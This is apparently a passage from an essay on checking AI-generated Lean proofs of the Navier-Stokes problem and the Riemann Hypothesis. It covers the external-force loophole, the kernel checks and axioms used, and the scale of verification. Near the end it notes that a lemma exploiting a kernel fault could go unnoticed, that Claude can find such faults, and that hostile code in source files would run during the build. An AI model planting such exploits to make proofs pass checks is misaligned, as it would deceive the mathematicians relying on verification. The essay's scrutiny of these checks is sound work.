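There is good evidence that the proof is valid, though the checks are described only briefly. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura said that the proof has hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean and that community members had checked it with checkers they built themselves. He did not name the checkers or discuss axioms, and as Lean's creator he has an interest in its reputation. There is also a 166-page manuscript. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but find the manuscript very hard to learn from. OpenAI's models produced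 both the manuscript and the Lean code, so the two are not fully independent, but a gap in the manuscript would probably have stopped the formalization.

The doubt about the problem concerns one term in the equations, which read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an external force. OpenAI's agents applied such a force, which Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* compares to flicking a spinning top to see whether it falls over. Many mathematicians want to know what a fluid does without an external force.

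Charles Fefferman's official description of the Navier-Stokes problem for the Clay Institute lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Two say that a smooth solution always exists without an outside force. The other two say that for some starting flow and some smooth force, no smooth solution exists. The prize rules therefore allow a proof of breakdown to use a force. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls this route to the prize "a controversial loophole".

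The sketch below shows the difference. It is not OpenAI's code, and it leaves out the conditions on the starting flow `u₀` and the force `f`.

```lean
-- breakdown with an outside force
∃ u₀ f, ¬ HasSmoothSolution u₀ f

-- breakdown without one
∃ u₀, ¬ HasSmoothSolution u₀ 0
```

The second statement implies the first, since zero is one possible force, but not the reverse. A kernel can confirm a proof of either, and comparator will enforce whichever one the judge puts in the challenge. Someone can therefore accept every check of OpenAI's proof and still reasonably say that the question most mathematicians had in mind is open. Running more checkers would not resolve that objection.

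The statement also needs more careful reading here than for Fermat. A solution has to be smooth and have bounded energy, among other conditions, and the formal version of each condition can differ from the intended one. In the discussion he started in December 2025, Rute pointed to a public collection of the Millennium problems in Lean that came close to providing usable challenge files, but it seemed to him to import a lot from outside Mathlib.

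### The Riemann Hypothesis

Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code but no ordinary proof, so the case for the proof rested entirely on checking the code. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said that a machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages and that nobody could read it. He also admitted that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", and said that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

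That article expected the review to take weeks. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, certified the result in a day. They could be so quick partly because the statement was already in Mathlib:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to give it one. The `1 / 2` is a fraction because `s.re` is a real number, so this is not the whole-number division that spoiled a miniF2F problem.

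People had written and used these definitions well before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the formal statement and a proof, from the same project, of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A badly wrong definition would probably have hindered that work.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of his checks. The table shows their status on 22 November, as reported in iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) and HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

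| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files (17,374,215 lines) | No errors |
| nanoda, on the full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche, on the full export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all, five of them after a higher step limit |
| Comparison of the five main statements | All matched, with two separate tools |
| Axioms | The three standard ones |
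| Official kernel, on the full export | Still running |
| End-to-end check | Still running |

The five files that needed a second attempt are no cause for concern, because a step limit only stops a kernel from running too long, and raising it does not relax any rule.

The official kernel's entry is odder because the joint statement of 21 November lists that kernel among the checkers used. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the statement. The organisations may have finished their own replay, or they may have meant the check the kernel makes as Lean compiles each file. The difference matters little, because other kernels had accepted the full export by then.

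The same statement names con-leche and a second checker, con-ron, and says both come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. These formal proofs address worries about bugs in the checkers, such as the one that the official kernel and nanoda shared in August, though Mint presents them as an answer to worries about Lean's underlying logic.

The organisations ran the checkers on an inert export, away from any hostile code in the source files. Producing that export requires compiling the library. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, which follows an Associated Press report, says that dozens of people did this independently and got the same proof file. The identical files show that everyone was checking the same object, but they don't prove that the build was harmless, because the same hostile code would run on every machine. A mathematician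 without a large computer can skip the build, download the file, confirm its fingerprint and run a kernel on it.

Sutherland also used the theorem to derive statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This tests the definition rather than the proof, since a formal statement that was accidentally too weak would not have implied them.

Alpöge claimed that his method also proves the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. iXBT notes that the library covers all Dirichlet L-functions, which include the zeta function, but not the wider classes for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures. The generalised version needs a little more caution because the certificate, as quoted in the press, mentions only the statement and proof of the Riemann Hypothesis itself. Anyone who plans to rely on the generalised version should read the other statements that Sutherland compared.

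### What size changes

Most of the time needed to check a huge proof goes into compiling it. Buzzard found that Anthropic's Fermat library took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a machine with 96 processor cores. The library has only about five times as many lines, so each line took around four times as long. Once the export exists, a fast kernel needs minutes. Sutherland's nanoda time agrees with the Lean Kernel Arena's figures. At the speed nanoda reaches on Mathlib, 17 million lines would take a little under two hours of processor time, or about half an hour on four cores.

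Memory is the other obstacle, because a kernel has to keep a large part of the library at hand in case a later proof cites an earlier theorem. The official kernel needs 10 GB for Mathlib. If memory use grows in proportion to length, it would need something like 65 GB for the Riemann proof, which is more than a laptop can provide but easy for a university.

A much larger proof doesn't necessarily have many more definitions to compare. The final proof in the Fermat library uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, with all the definitions they need, but the judge compares only the definitions in the final statement, which come from Mathlib. The kernel checks the rest. However, anyone who builds on the library by citing an intermediate lemma has to trust that its statement means what its name suggests, because nobody has compared those lemmas with anything.

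Exceptions are also impractical to review in very large proofs. The Lean proofs of olympiad problems that Harmonic published in July 2025 used native evaluation. In the thread that Rute started, Niels Voss recalled that Kim Morrison had gone through the uses by hand and judged them fine, if a bit scary. Nobody could do that for millions of lines, so it matters that the Fermat and Riemann proofs need only the three standard axioms.

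A short human proof used to provide a second check. The de Bruijn factor, which the blog Computational Complexity (2026) defines as the length of the formal proof divided by that of the human one, gives an idea of how much of that check has been lost. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has more than a thousand lines of Lean for each page of its manuscript, so a specialist can work through the argument at a small fraction of the length. Alpöge's proof has about 70 lines for each page of the draft, so his written version is hardly shorter than the code and would be no easier to read.

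People caught DeepSeek's invalid proofs by reading the mathematics, but in a library of 175,187 files, a lemma that exploited a kernel fault would look like all the others. Tristan Stérin's search showed that Claude can find such faults, so the Hindustan Times was too quick to take comfort in the idea that two kernels are unlikely to share a bug.

The Riemann proof had by far the strongest check of the three. Separately written kernels, two of them verified, checked it, and many outsiders took part. iXBT reported that none of the completed checks had found an error. Repeating a check after a kernel repair is quick, since con-leche checks the whole proof in about three minutes.
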